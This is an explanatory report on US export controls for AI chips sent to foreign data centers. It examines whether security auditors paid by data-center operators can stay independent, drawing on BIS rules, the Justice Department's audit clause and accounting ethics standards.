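# Auditor independence when data-center operators pay for their own security audits

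## Data-center security audits and the people who pay for them

In a data-center security audit, an outside auditor compares the building, its equipment and its records with a written standard and reports to someone who will rely on the result. Companies that rent out computing power have bought such audits for years to reassure their customers. Export controls on AI chips added another reason for audits. When the United States allows advanced chips to go to a data center abroad, it can attach conditions about where the chips will stay, how the operator (the company running the data center) will guard them and who may use them. Officials in Washington cannot tell remotely whether the operator keeps those conditions, so an export-compliance audit checks on site. The operator, or the exporter selling to it, usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

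### Why governments restrict AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized processors, most of them designed by a handful of companies, above all Nvidia in the United States. Chips are easier to control than software or know-how because someone has to ship them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices chip exports, has tightened its controls in steps since October 2022. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier AI models need, for both military and civilian uses.

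BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). Roughly, this is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

A buyer can get around the restriction at a foreign data center in two ways. One is to move the chips: servers arrive in Malaysia or Singapore with valid paperwork, and someone later sends them to a country that the exporter could not have supplied directly. By mid-November 2026 Singapore had charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In the same week Malaysia's trade ministry was checking with customs whether chips imported by a local unit of Megaspeed, a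 Singapore cloud company, had left the country, as reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). These are allegations, and Malaysia's prime minister said that nothing so far indicated such shipments.

The other way is remote access, in which a barred company or its subsidiary opens an account with the data center and uses the chips over a network without moving them. For years this fell outside the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and repeated that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS partly closed this gap in November 2026. A supplier now needs a license for chips that it knows will go into a data center providing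 more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said it aimed to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipment.

An auditor needs different evidence for each route, because a careful count of the racks will reveal a missing server but not who has logged in.

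### What an auditor examines

The export rules indicate most of the subjects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End-User (Data Center VEU) status, under which BIS can approve a foreign operator in advance to receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. The annex on these operators, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers physical, cyber and personnel security, and any ties that the operator's parents, subsidiaries or staff have to foreign militaries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on selling certain chips to China, addresses customer identity by requiring an exporter to describe how the recipient screens its customers and to list intended remote users from China and six other countries.

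| Subject | What the auditor wants to know | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Is every controlled chip still in the building? | Serial numbers matched to shipping and customs papers; a physical count; repair and disposal records |
| Physical security | Could someone carry a server out, or walk in? | Door logs, camera footage, guard rosters, a tour of the site |
| Network security | Could an outsider, or another site, reach the chips? | Network maps, system settings, traffic logs, attempted break-ins by testers |
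| Staff access | Who can enter the halls or control the machines? | Staff lists, background checks, badge records, logs of administrator accounts |
| Customer identity and ownership | Who rents the chips, and who stands behind them? | Contracts, company registers, declarations of ownership, payment records, login locations |

This evidence varies in strength. The inventory is the easiest to check because a chip is either there or not, but a count holds only for the day of the visit, and an operator with warning can prepare for it. Logs are only as reliable as their source. FedRAMP (2026), the US government program that reviews the security of cloud services sold to federal agencies, uses the term "deterministic telemetry" for verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and records a reproducible observation of a system. The definition excludes the output of generative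 AI. By that standard, an auditor should pull a log from the machine and not accept a spreadsheet typed up by the operator's staff, though the operator's administrators still control the machine.

Deciding where to stop collecting network evidence is also difficult. Morrison Foerster explains that the 12 million TPP threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single whole. A customer using 400 H200s in each of two buildings would be under the threshold in each building but over it in total. An auditor whose contract covers only one address could miss this without making a mistake.

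Ownership is even harder to verify. BIS guidance in May 2026 confirmed that selling advanced chips to a firm with a Chinese parent requires a license wherever the firm is located (Quartz, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the November rule, which calls for "robust due diligence" covering direct and indirect ownership. An auditor who copies a company register entry into a report is recording only what somebody filed, which may be out of date or may name an intermediate company instead of the real owner. Megaspeed was once 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). One of its directors left the board in December 2023, but its foreign subsidiaries' filings still listed that director almost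 three years later.

### Audits and other kinds of check

People in this field use "audit", "certification" and "verification" loosely, but the differences matter because a different person vouches for the result of each.

An attestation is a company's own signed statement about itself. Export paperwork contains many of them, often under other names. The January 2026 rule, for example, requires the exporter to "certify", among other things, that the chips will not serve a military end use. This is an attestation because no outsider has checked the claim. Attestations carry weight because lying in one is penalized, but they cover only what the signer knows. Nvidia said that it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that $787 million of Nvidia chips reached the company afterwards. Nvidia's statement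 could still be true, since chips also travel through server makers and resellers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule requires an outside laboratory to confirm the chips' performance before they leave the United States. The exporter chooses the laboratory. The laboratory may test only a sample of the chips, which it selects itself. The result is about as reliable as any evidence in this area, but it shows only how fast the chips are, not where they go next.

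Public officials carry out government inspections, and the state pays them. An inspection need not end in a published conclusion. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysian officials visited data centers where Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was a tenant. The trade ministry then had to explain that such visits were regular monitoring and did not mean it had cleared the company.

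A certification is an authorized body's decision that a company or product meets a standard. It lasts until it expires or the body withdraws it. Certifiers often rely on an examination done by someone else. Under FedRAMP, for example, a cloud provider typically hires an independent assessor, and the program then makes the final assessment and decides whether to certify.

An audit consists of an examination and the auditor's opinion, and it grants no status. Its value depends entirely on whether the reader believes the auditor, so the terms on which the auditor works matter more than they would for a laboratory test, which a second laboratory could repeat.

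On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that a US law firm would verify its compliance with export controls and lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Outsiders would do the counting, as in an audit, but a law firm acts for its client, and the client ordinarily decides who else may read the findings. Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, eleven days after the announcement.

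### Who pays and who reads the report

Five parties have a part in an export-compliance audit: the exporter, the operator, the auditor, BIS and the host government.

The exporter, which may be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor, sells the chips and usually applies for the license. Some sellers run their own checks. According to Teoh, Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer.

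The operator receives the chips and rents out their computing power. Two companies can share this role, one owning the building and the other the servers inside it. After the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, the data-center company DayOne cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). When two companies share the role, the landlord will normally hold the door logs and the tenant the customer accounts, and an auditor working for one may have no right to the other's records.

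BIS grants or refuses the license and can punish a breach, but it has no police powers abroad. The host government has those powers but may have different priorities. Teoh reports that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, though it has required a permit to export US chips since July 2025. It does not oblige data centers to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysian customs may therefore notice chips leaving the country, while the ministry may never learn about a customer who uses them remotely. Governments also don't always share what they know. Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their US counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

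Customers pay the operator for computing time, and the operator uses that income to pay the exporter for chips and the auditor for the audit. BIS pays none of them. The auditor delivers its report to the operator, who passes it to the exporter, who submits it to BIS in support of a license. If the exporter commissions the audit, the auditor delivers the report directly to the exporter, who also wants the sale to go through. The host government receives a copy if its own law requires one or if someone chooses to send it. Unless a rule requires the auditor to report directly to BIS, everyone who handles the report before BIS has a commercial interest in its contents.

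The operator buys the audit report, but BIS relies on it to learn about violations. The operator needs a report that lets it keep receiving chips, and a clean report does that even when it is wrong. Lenders add to the pressure. Teoh quotes an investment banker in Malaysia as saying that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had opened a probe into it. An auditor who finds a violation therefore does what BIS wants but harms the client that pays the bill and decides whether to hire the firm again.

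### An operator in Malaysia

A hypothetical operator in Malaysia has 5,000 controlled chips, each about as powerful as an H200, and rents computing power to a company registered in Singapore. The United States now requires licenses for advanced chips bound for either country because it considers both to carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in the words of the November rule quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The customer's parent may be Chinese. The customer's only shareholder on the Singapore register is a holding company in a third country, and nobody at the operator has pressed to find out who owns that holding company. The operator pays its auditor $400,000 a year, or $80 a chip.

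Much of this audit should go smoothly. The auditor counts 5,000 chips, matches the serial numbers to the shipping papers, tests the doors and reads the administrator logs. The operator has no reason to resist these checks, because it has not moved any chips. The trouble is all in the customer file. A customer with a Chinese parent crosses the 12 million TPP threshold if it rents more than about 760 chips, some 15% of the total. The same customer could rent all 5,000 without crossing it if neither its parent nor any owner further up were Chinese.

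The auditor can stop at the register entry and truthfully report that the operator collected ownership documents from its customer. Or the auditor can ask who owns the holding company, trace the bank account used to pay the invoices and check where the logins come from. That takes more hours, and the operator may lose a large customer as a result. The fee is $400,000 either way, and the operator chooses next year's auditor.

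## What US export rules require of outside auditors

BIS has twice called for outside examiners in its rules on AI chips. In January 2025 it called for a yearly attestation of data-center security, but it never enforced that rule and rescinded it in November 2026. In January 2026 it required laboratory tests of certain chips before they leave the United States. Neither rule now requires an outside auditor to inspect a foreign data center.

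An auditor's independence from the company it audits depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who receives the report and who can remove the auditor. The table lists these details for four export rules and for a Justice Department rule on personal data, which has a more general audit clause. "Not specified" means that the agency left the point open, so in practice the company usually decides.

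| Rule | Outside examiner | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the result | Who can remove the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU (October 2024) | None; US officials review | – | – | – | – |
| AI Diffusion Rule, security annex (January 2025; rescinded) | FedRAMP-accredited assessor, yearly | Not specified | Not specified | BIS must have access | Not specified |
| H200 rule (January 2026) | Testing laboratory, every shipment | Exporter, by implication | Exporter, by implication | Exporter, who submits it to BIS | BIS, at any time |
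| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | None in BIS's summary | – | – | – | – |
| Justice Department data rule (January 2025) | "Independent" auditor, yearly | Not specified | Not specified | The audited company | Not specified |

### Data Center VEU: officials instead of auditors

The Bureau of Industry and Security designed the Data Center VEU program so that government officials run the entire approval process. The operator, or an exporter on its behalf, submits a description of the data center that covers physical and network security at each site, staff access, the network's design and suppliers, and the plan for handling security incidents. The October 2024 rule also called for a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prevented the operator from giving one, and an account of how much computing power each use would need.

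The operator supplies all of this information itself. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then evaluates it, along with the operator's export-control record and its relationships with US and foreign companies. The committee also considers whether the host government has assured the United States that the technology will be safe and used securely. The host government must approach the Commerce and State Departments itself to give these assurances. They could be valuable because only the host government can send police to the site, but they are promises about the future and don't establish whether the building is secure.

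If the committee approves, BIS sends a letter that lists the permitted items and the conditions. The operator may have to keep out people who work for blacklisted companies, for example, or limit the computing power it provides to certain customers. Twice a year it reports its chip inventory, when the chips arrived, how it is using them and who its customers are. It must also let US officials inspect the site.

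The rule mentions "third-party monitoring" once, as an example of a security measure that an applicant might describe. An operator could hire an auditor and attach the report to its application, but BIS does not require one. The officials who do the checking are independent of the operator, which does not pay them and cannot dismiss them. However, BIS set no timetable for on-site reviews, which take place "as necessary", so the protection depends on how often inspectors have the staff and money to visit.

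### The annex that called for yearly attestation

On January 15, 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Its annex on Data Center VEU is the closest BIS has come to requiring an outside audit of a foreign data center. Under the annex, operators had to follow NIST 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, at the "FedRAMP High" level, then FedRAMP's strictest. Each year, a "Third-Party Assessment Organization", FedRAMP's name at the time for an accredited assessor, had to attest that the data center complied.

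To qualify, an assessor needed FedRAMP's accreditation and had to have completed at least one cloud provider's certification at the High level. These requirements concerned competence, and the annex added none of its own on financial ties between assessor and operator.

BIS also did not specify who would hire the assessor or pay the fee. Under FedRAMP, the cloud provider typically hires its own assessor, which suggests the annex would have brought the same commercial relationship into export control. A foreign operator would probably have picked a firm from the accredited list, negotiated a price and decided each year whether to keep it.

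The clause also left unclear how BIS would receive the attestation. It had to be "made available to BIS", which could mean that the operator sends it every year or keeps a copy on file until asked. The clause did not cover drafts or failed attempts, so an operator whose first assessor refused to attest could have tried a second, and BIS would have seen only the successful result.

BIS gave itself no power to disqualify an assessor. FedRAMP could have withdrawn a firm's accreditation, but it works for the agencies that buy cloud services and may not have known or cared that an assessor had missed an export violation. BIS could penalize the operator by revoking its status in one country or worldwide, refusing it chips or denying licenses. It could also audit the operator's records and buildings. A BIS official who distrusted an assessor's work would therefore have had to repeat the work or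 penalize the operator.

The most serious limit was the scope of the attestation, which covered only the NIST requirements. The annex contained many other demands, and for these BIS relied on the operator's own word unless it chose to check:

- a count of controlled chips at every facility each February 1 and August 1, including those lost, damaged, relocated or resold;
- disclosure of Chinese ownership stakes and debts above a small minimum;
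- vetting of everyone with unescorted access to the data center;
- continuing checks on end users.

Read literally, the attestation did not even extend to the annex's ban on windows in the core server areas.

NIST 800-53 mainly protects a system and its information from intruders and the organization's own staff. Export control also has to account for the organization itself breaking the rules, since a well-guarded data center can still rent its chips to a forbidden customer. In the Malaysian example, a FedRAMP assessor would have spent most of its time checking the doors, the network and the administrator accounts, where the operator had nothing to hide. It would not have been instructed to find out who owned the customer's holding company.

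The annex never went into practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though the annex was still in the printed regulations in June 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*). The announcement caused some confusion about what still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that exporters still needed licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, because that requirement predated the rule. BIS ended the uncertainty in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it.

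No operator ever had to obtain the attestation, so there is no record of what assessors would have found or charged. Anyone reviving the clause would also have to rewrite it, because FedRAMP has renamed its High level "Class D" and now calls the accredited firms "independent assessors", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

### The laboratory clause in the H200 rule

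The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule contains the most detailed provisions on an outside examiner. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chip exports from the United States to China and Macau. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, well below the TPP limit. Among other conditions, a qualified laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

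To qualify, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. It must not be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, or hold any ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the sale. It also must not profit from the sale "other than by the fees they are paid" for the test.

That exception is broad. In the preamble, BIS wrote that laboratories "must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers", but the regulation itself prohibits less. It excludes laboratories that would gain from the sale as investors, but allows them to depend on the seller as a client. A laboratory that owns no part of a chip company but earns 60% of its revenue by testing the company's other products certainly has a tie to it. The laboratory still appears to qualify, because those other contracts are not a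 benefit from this particular export. The wording also does not clearly rule out a fee that is due only if the chips pass.

Two provisions imply that the exporter chooses the laboratory, though BIS never says so outright. The exporter gives BIS the laboratory's name and address, and if BIS disqualifies that laboratory, the exporter notifies BIS of the replacement. The laboratory does not need BIS's approval in advance. Since the exporter arranges the test, it presumably pays for it.

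The market may be small. BIS expected about 100 additional license applications a year and named only two products as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A laboratory that specialized in this work could have so few clients that losing any one of them would hurt its business.

The laboratory confirms that the chips' computing performance, memory bandwidth, built-in memory and rate of data transfer to other chips are no higher than the application states. It has the right to pick the sample itself, so the exporter cannot hand over a few slow chips for testing and ship faster ones. A data-center auditor could likewise insist on choosing which halls to count and which customer files to open.

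The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who submits it to BIS before shipping. The rule has no procedure for a failed test. A laboratory that measures a chip above the stated limit would presumably withhold the certificate, but it has no duty to tell BIS why, or even that the test took place. The exporter doesn't have to name the laboratory until shortly before export, so it could take the same batch to another laboratory without BIS learning of the first test. The harm is limited because the test is a physical measurement, so a second honest laboratory should measure the same speed as the first.

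BIS may revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", by sending a letter to an exporter or posting a notice on the BIS website. Every exporter working with that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it reports a new laboratory. Exporters therefore have a reason to avoid laboratories that BIS distrusts, because a revocation could hold up their sales.

This power is strong on paper, and BIS can use it without proving misconduct, but it first needs some sign that a laboratory is doing poor work. BIS wrote that it will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of exporters' certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which could include testing chips a second time. The exporter can also drop a laboratory, and the rule doesn't require it to explain why. Laboratories therefore have a reason to be lenient, because BIS may not notice poor work but the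 client will notice strict testing.

The laboratory's work ends before the chips leave the United States. The same license application covers the data center that will receive them, but BIS does not require an outside examiner for that part. The exporter describes the building's physical security and forwards the recipient's account of how it screens customers. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not pass model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. The exporter may do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", meaning by asking the recipient.

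There is a practical reason for the difference. The chip's speed determines whether the rule applies, and engineers already know how to measure it. BIS would have had to write a new standard before an auditor could examine customer screening in China. Still, the rule requires an independent check of the chip's speed but not of the claims that depend on the recipient's honesty.

### Remote access: due diligence without an auditor

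In the November 2026 rule, BIS turned to the customers who use chips over a network. The license requirement applies above 12 million TPP. For the H200, whose performance is more exactly 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the calculation is:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A data center can therefore provide up to 757 H200s to these customers without crossing the threshold. Operators often install these chips in servers of eight. At that size, 94 servers (752 chips) stay below the threshold and 95 (760 chips) exceed it. It takes fewer chips to reach the threshold if they are faster, about 571 if each is just under the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP.

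TPP measures capacity, not use over time, so on its face the threshold would catch 800 H200s rented for a week but not 700 rented for a year. It is less clear whether an auditor should count several customers together. BIS refers to "companies" from the restricted countries in its summary but to "an entity" later in the preamble. If ten unrelated Chinese customers rent 80 chips each, none comes close to the threshold alone, but together they have 800. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding them up, and a cautious auditor would do so.

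BIS also excluded "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online retailers and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. To confirm that a Chinese customer qualified for this exception, an auditor would have to find out what the customer was running. Ownership records would not show this, and the operator may have promised its customers not to look at their work.

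Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must themselves investigate customers and their owners. BIS's summary does not mention an outside auditor, and none of the four main changes Morrison Foerster lists is an audit requirement. An operator may still hire an auditor to show that it took this duty seriously, but the operator then decides what the auditor examines and who reads the report.

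An exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve restricted customers above the threshold. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and they allow officials to infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. An audit that reveals a customer's Chinese parent gives the operator knowledge it may not have had before. An operator that fears such a finding has a reason to keep the audit narrow, but if officials can show that it did so to avoid the facts, they can treat it as having known.

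The rule also covers changes after the original sale, so a data center that complied when the chips arrived needs a license if it later provides too much computing power to restricted customers. A yearly audit in January would miss a customer who arrives in March and leaves in October, unless the auditor reviews the contracts and logs for the whole period. Data centers that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

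BIS could still add an audit requirement. This is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. BIS has also given host governments a reason to care about the quality of checks by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements for chips.

### What is left of Data Center VEU

The AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, had changed the Data Center VEU program as well as adding the annex. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* shows the program's application requirements as of June 2026. By then, only applicants for "national" validated end-user status, which is approved country by country, had to list their customers. They also had to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, for instance from "ping times to nearby secure servers".

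A ping time is how long a message takes to reach another computer and return. Signals in optical fiber cover roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometers from the server. An outsider who controls the server could run this check without relying on the operator's paperwork. But BIS asked applicants only to describe their ability to run the check, and did not require anyone else to run it.

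BIS created Data Center VEU in a separate rule in October 2024, so the program most likely continues in its original form after the rescission, with government review and no assessor. This is not certain, because the November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the program, and BIS does not mention the program in its summary of the changes.

An individual license or approval could also require an audit. BIS publishes the names of validated end-users in the regulations but sets their conditions in individual letters. The licenses for large data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might name an auditor or not mention one. Outsiders generally cannot check, because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the chip rules, keeps most information about individual licenses confidential. Customers and lenders who hear that a Gulf operator "meets US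 security conditions" cannot tell from that statement whether anyone outside the company has verified it.

### The Justice Department's audit clause

Another US security rule does require a yearly audit. The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, published in the Federal Register in January 2025, limits dealings that could give China and other "countries of concern" access to Americans' personal data. It allows some transactions, including certain contracts with vendors, if the US company meets security requirements. A company that engages in these "restricted transactions" must have an audit for each calendar year in which it does so. CustomsMobile's *Due diligence for restricted transactions* reproduces the full audit clause, 28 CFR 202.1002.

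In some respects it is a better model for data centers than the laboratory clause. The auditor examines the company's transactions over the preceding 12 months, so the audit would still cover a customer who came and left during that time. The written report must set out the method, including the documents, people and systems examined, and describe security weaknesses and any occasions when the safeguards failed. A reader could therefore judge how thorough the auditor had been, whereas a laboratory's certificate under the H200 rule only confirms that the chips match their description.

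The auditor submits the report to the audited company within 60 days of finishing the audit, and the company must keep it for at least ten years. The clause does not require either of them to send it to the Justice Department. Officials who want to see the report have to ask for it, and they need some reason to ask that particular company.

Under the clause, the auditor must be qualified and competent, must not be a person or country that the rule restricts, and "must be independent". The Justice Department did not define "independent" in the clause, so each company has to decide for itself what the word rules out. The clause does not address the auditor's fee, other business between the auditor and the company, or whether the company may dismiss an auditor after an unwelcome report. It also does not require the auditor to come from outside the company, so on the wording alone an employee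 in a separate internal audit department might qualify. The H200 rule at least forbids a financial stake.

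## What auditor independence means and how payment can bend a finding

The Justice Department did not define "independent" in its audit clause. Accountants have argued over the word for decades, because US law has required listed companies to hire independent auditors since the 1930s. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), which writes the profession's international ethics code, distinguishes two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact, which IESBA calls "independence of mind", if no interest or relationship biases the auditor's judgment. An auditor is independent in appearance if a "reasonable and informed third party" who knew the relevant facts would see no serious reason for suspicion. This third party need not be an accountant, but must know enough to weigh the facts impartially.

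An auditor can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the other way around. Suppose the lead auditor at the Malaysian data center is married to the operator's finance director but still writes an honest report. BIS would have good reason to distrust the report. Another auditor, with no family ties to the operator and no shares in it, might drop a question about the customer's owner to keep the contract.

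BIS cannot directly observe whether an auditor is biased, so its rules have to cover things it can see, such as shareholdings, fees and family ties. Such rules may improve only the appearance of independence. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that this happened repeatedly in US accounting. In 2000, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, proposed to ban auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audited. After the accounting firms lobbied against the ban, the SEC settled for a weaker rule requiring companies to disclose what they paid for such services.

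### Competence and access

An independent auditor can still do a poor audit. DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the market's assessment of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Simunic and Stein's *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (1986) sets out this definition and the theory behind it.

Competence and access mostly affect how likely an auditor is to find a violation. An auditor who cannot interpret an administrator log will miss violations recorded in it, and so will an expert whom the operator never allows to see the log. Independence mostly affects how likely the auditor is to report a violation once it is found. If one auditor finds 80% of violations and reports half of those, and another finds only 40% but reports them all, BIS would learn of 40% of violations from either one. But the first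 auditor needs different contract terms, and the second needs training or better access.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond a single AI model to the system around it. They found that access to information and resources strongly influenced how people designed these audits. They also noted that work that people call an AI audit often lacks independent oversight.

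In practice the two chances are hard to separate, because an auditor who would rather not report a violation can avoid discovering it. The auditor in Malaysia who checks nothing beyond the company register never has to decide whether to report that the customer has a Chinese parent.

### Six questions to ask about an audit

People often reduce independence to the question of who pays. Payment is one of six things that the operator may control.

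| Question | What the operator can do if it has control |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Choose a firm with a reputation for easy passes |
| Who pays? | Bargain the fee down until the auditor can afford only a few days on site |
| Who sets the scope? | Leave customer ownership out of the contract |
| Who receives the report? | Ask for changes to a draft, or put the report in a drawer |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | Punish an unwelcome finding |
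| Who buys other services from the auditor? | Offer or withdraw consulting work worth more than the audit |

The answers need not all be the same. Under BIS's H200 rule, for example, the exporter selects the laboratory, but the laboratory picks its own sample. A government could assign an auditor to the Malaysian operator and still make the operator pay. The operator could not then look for a lenient firm, though it might still negotiate the auditor's hours. Or the operator could choose and pay the auditor under a five-year contract it had no right to cancel, and the auditor would have little reason to fear losing the client until the fifth year.

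The same security firms that could audit a data center also sell network design, break-in tests and compliance advice. At the major accounting firms, services other than auditing brought in 66% of revenue and 70% of profits by 1999, according to Moore and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees made those firms' audits worse.

### Five threats

IESBA sorts the things that can compromise an auditor into five threats. They come from financial audit but carry over to data centers easily.

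A self-interest threat exists when money or some other interest could influence the auditor's judgment. The prospect of next year's fee is the most obvious example, but an unpaid bill can also create this threat. If the operator still owes $400,000 for last year's audit when the new report is due, the auditor may worry that a bad report will delay payment further. IESBA generally expects auditors to collect overdue fees before they issue the report.

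A self-review threat arises when auditors have to judge their own or a colleague's earlier work. For example, a security firm might design an operator's customer-screening procedure in March and audit it in November. If the procedure fails to catch foreign parent companies, the firm would have to tell the operator that the procedure it sold them was faulty.

The advocacy threat arises when an audit firm promotes its client's position. Suppose the firm helps the operator apply for Data Center VEU status and argues to BIS that the site is secure. If an auditor from the same firm later finds a serious weakness, the auditor would have to contradict that argument to the same officials.

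A familiarity threat arises from a long or close relationship. For example, the lead auditor may have visited the site every year for eight years, and a former colleague may now run the operator's compliance department. If that colleague says the customer's holding company is "just a tax arrangement", the auditor may accept an answer that a newcomer would check.

An intimidation threat exists when real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. The pressure can be mild. The University of Florida (2025) reported an experiment in which client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. These managers correctly expected that being difficult would discourage auditors from following up, even though it should have made the auditors suspicious. At a data center, the compliance manager might take three weeks to answer each question about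 the holding company and mention that another firm has quoted a lower price.

According to IESBA, a client that supplies a large share of a firm's fees creates both a self-interest and an intimidation threat. Under IESBA's code, the auditor can remove the cause, reduce the threat with a safeguard (such as having another firm redo part of the work) or turn the job down. IESBA forbids a fee that depends on the result of a financial audit, but it allows the client to pay the auditor and treats that as a risk for the auditor to manage.

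### The argument about payment

The case against auditee-paid audits rests on five premises:

1. The operator selects the auditor and pays the fee.
2. The operator wants a clean report.
3. The operator is more likely to replace an auditor who reports a violation.
4. The auditor wants to keep the client.
5. An auditor who leaves out a violation, or never looks for it, will often get away with it.

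If all five are true, some auditors will sometimes report less than they could have found.

The first premise describes ordinary practice. The second usually holds because the operator's supply of chips depends on the report, but an operator whose customer has lied to it may badly want to find out before BIS does. Financial auditing provides some evidence for the third. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report, though they concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether this makes audits worse. The fourth is true of nearly any business.

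Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what the auditor is checking. If an auditor overlooks an empty rack, the next person to count the chips will probably notice, but a customer's hidden parent company could go undetected for years. The argument is therefore much stronger for customer ownership than for chip inventory.

A simple inequality shows how the premises combine. Take a self-interested auditor who has already found a violation and is deciding whether to report it. Let V be the future fees from this operator and q the chance that reporting the violation will lose them. Let p be the chance that a missed violation later comes to light, and L what the auditor would then lose, in penalties, lawsuits and other business. Reporting costs the auditor q × V on average, and silence costs p × L. The auditor stays silent when

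q × V > p × L

The Malaysian operator pays $400,000 a year. Suppose the auditor expects to keep the work for five years, sees an even chance of losing it by reporting, and puts the chance of exposure at 5%:

q × V = 0.5 × (5 × $400,000) = $1,000,000

L must exceed $1,000,000 ÷ 0.05 = $20,000,000

Honesty pays better only if the auditor stands to lose more than $20 million, fifty times the yearly fee, by being dishonest. These numbers are illustrative because there are no records for estimating q or p, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

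| Illustrative assumption | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| Base case | $20 million |
| Chance of exposure is 1%, not 5% | $100 million |
| Chance of exposure is 25% | $4 million |
| Chance of losing the client is 10%, not 50% | $4 million |
| Operator also buys $1.2 million a year of consulting | $80 million |
| Auditor counts only a 20% profit on the audit fee | $4 million |

The last row is a fair objection to the base case. An auditor who loses a client also saves the cost of serving it and can send the staff elsewhere, so the true loss is closer to the profit than to the fee. But two other factors make silence more attractive. The operator could lose its chips and its lenders after a reported violation, leaving no business to audit, so q may be higher in export control than in accounting. Moore and colleagues also point out that people tend to risk a bigger loss later rather than accept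 a sure loss now.

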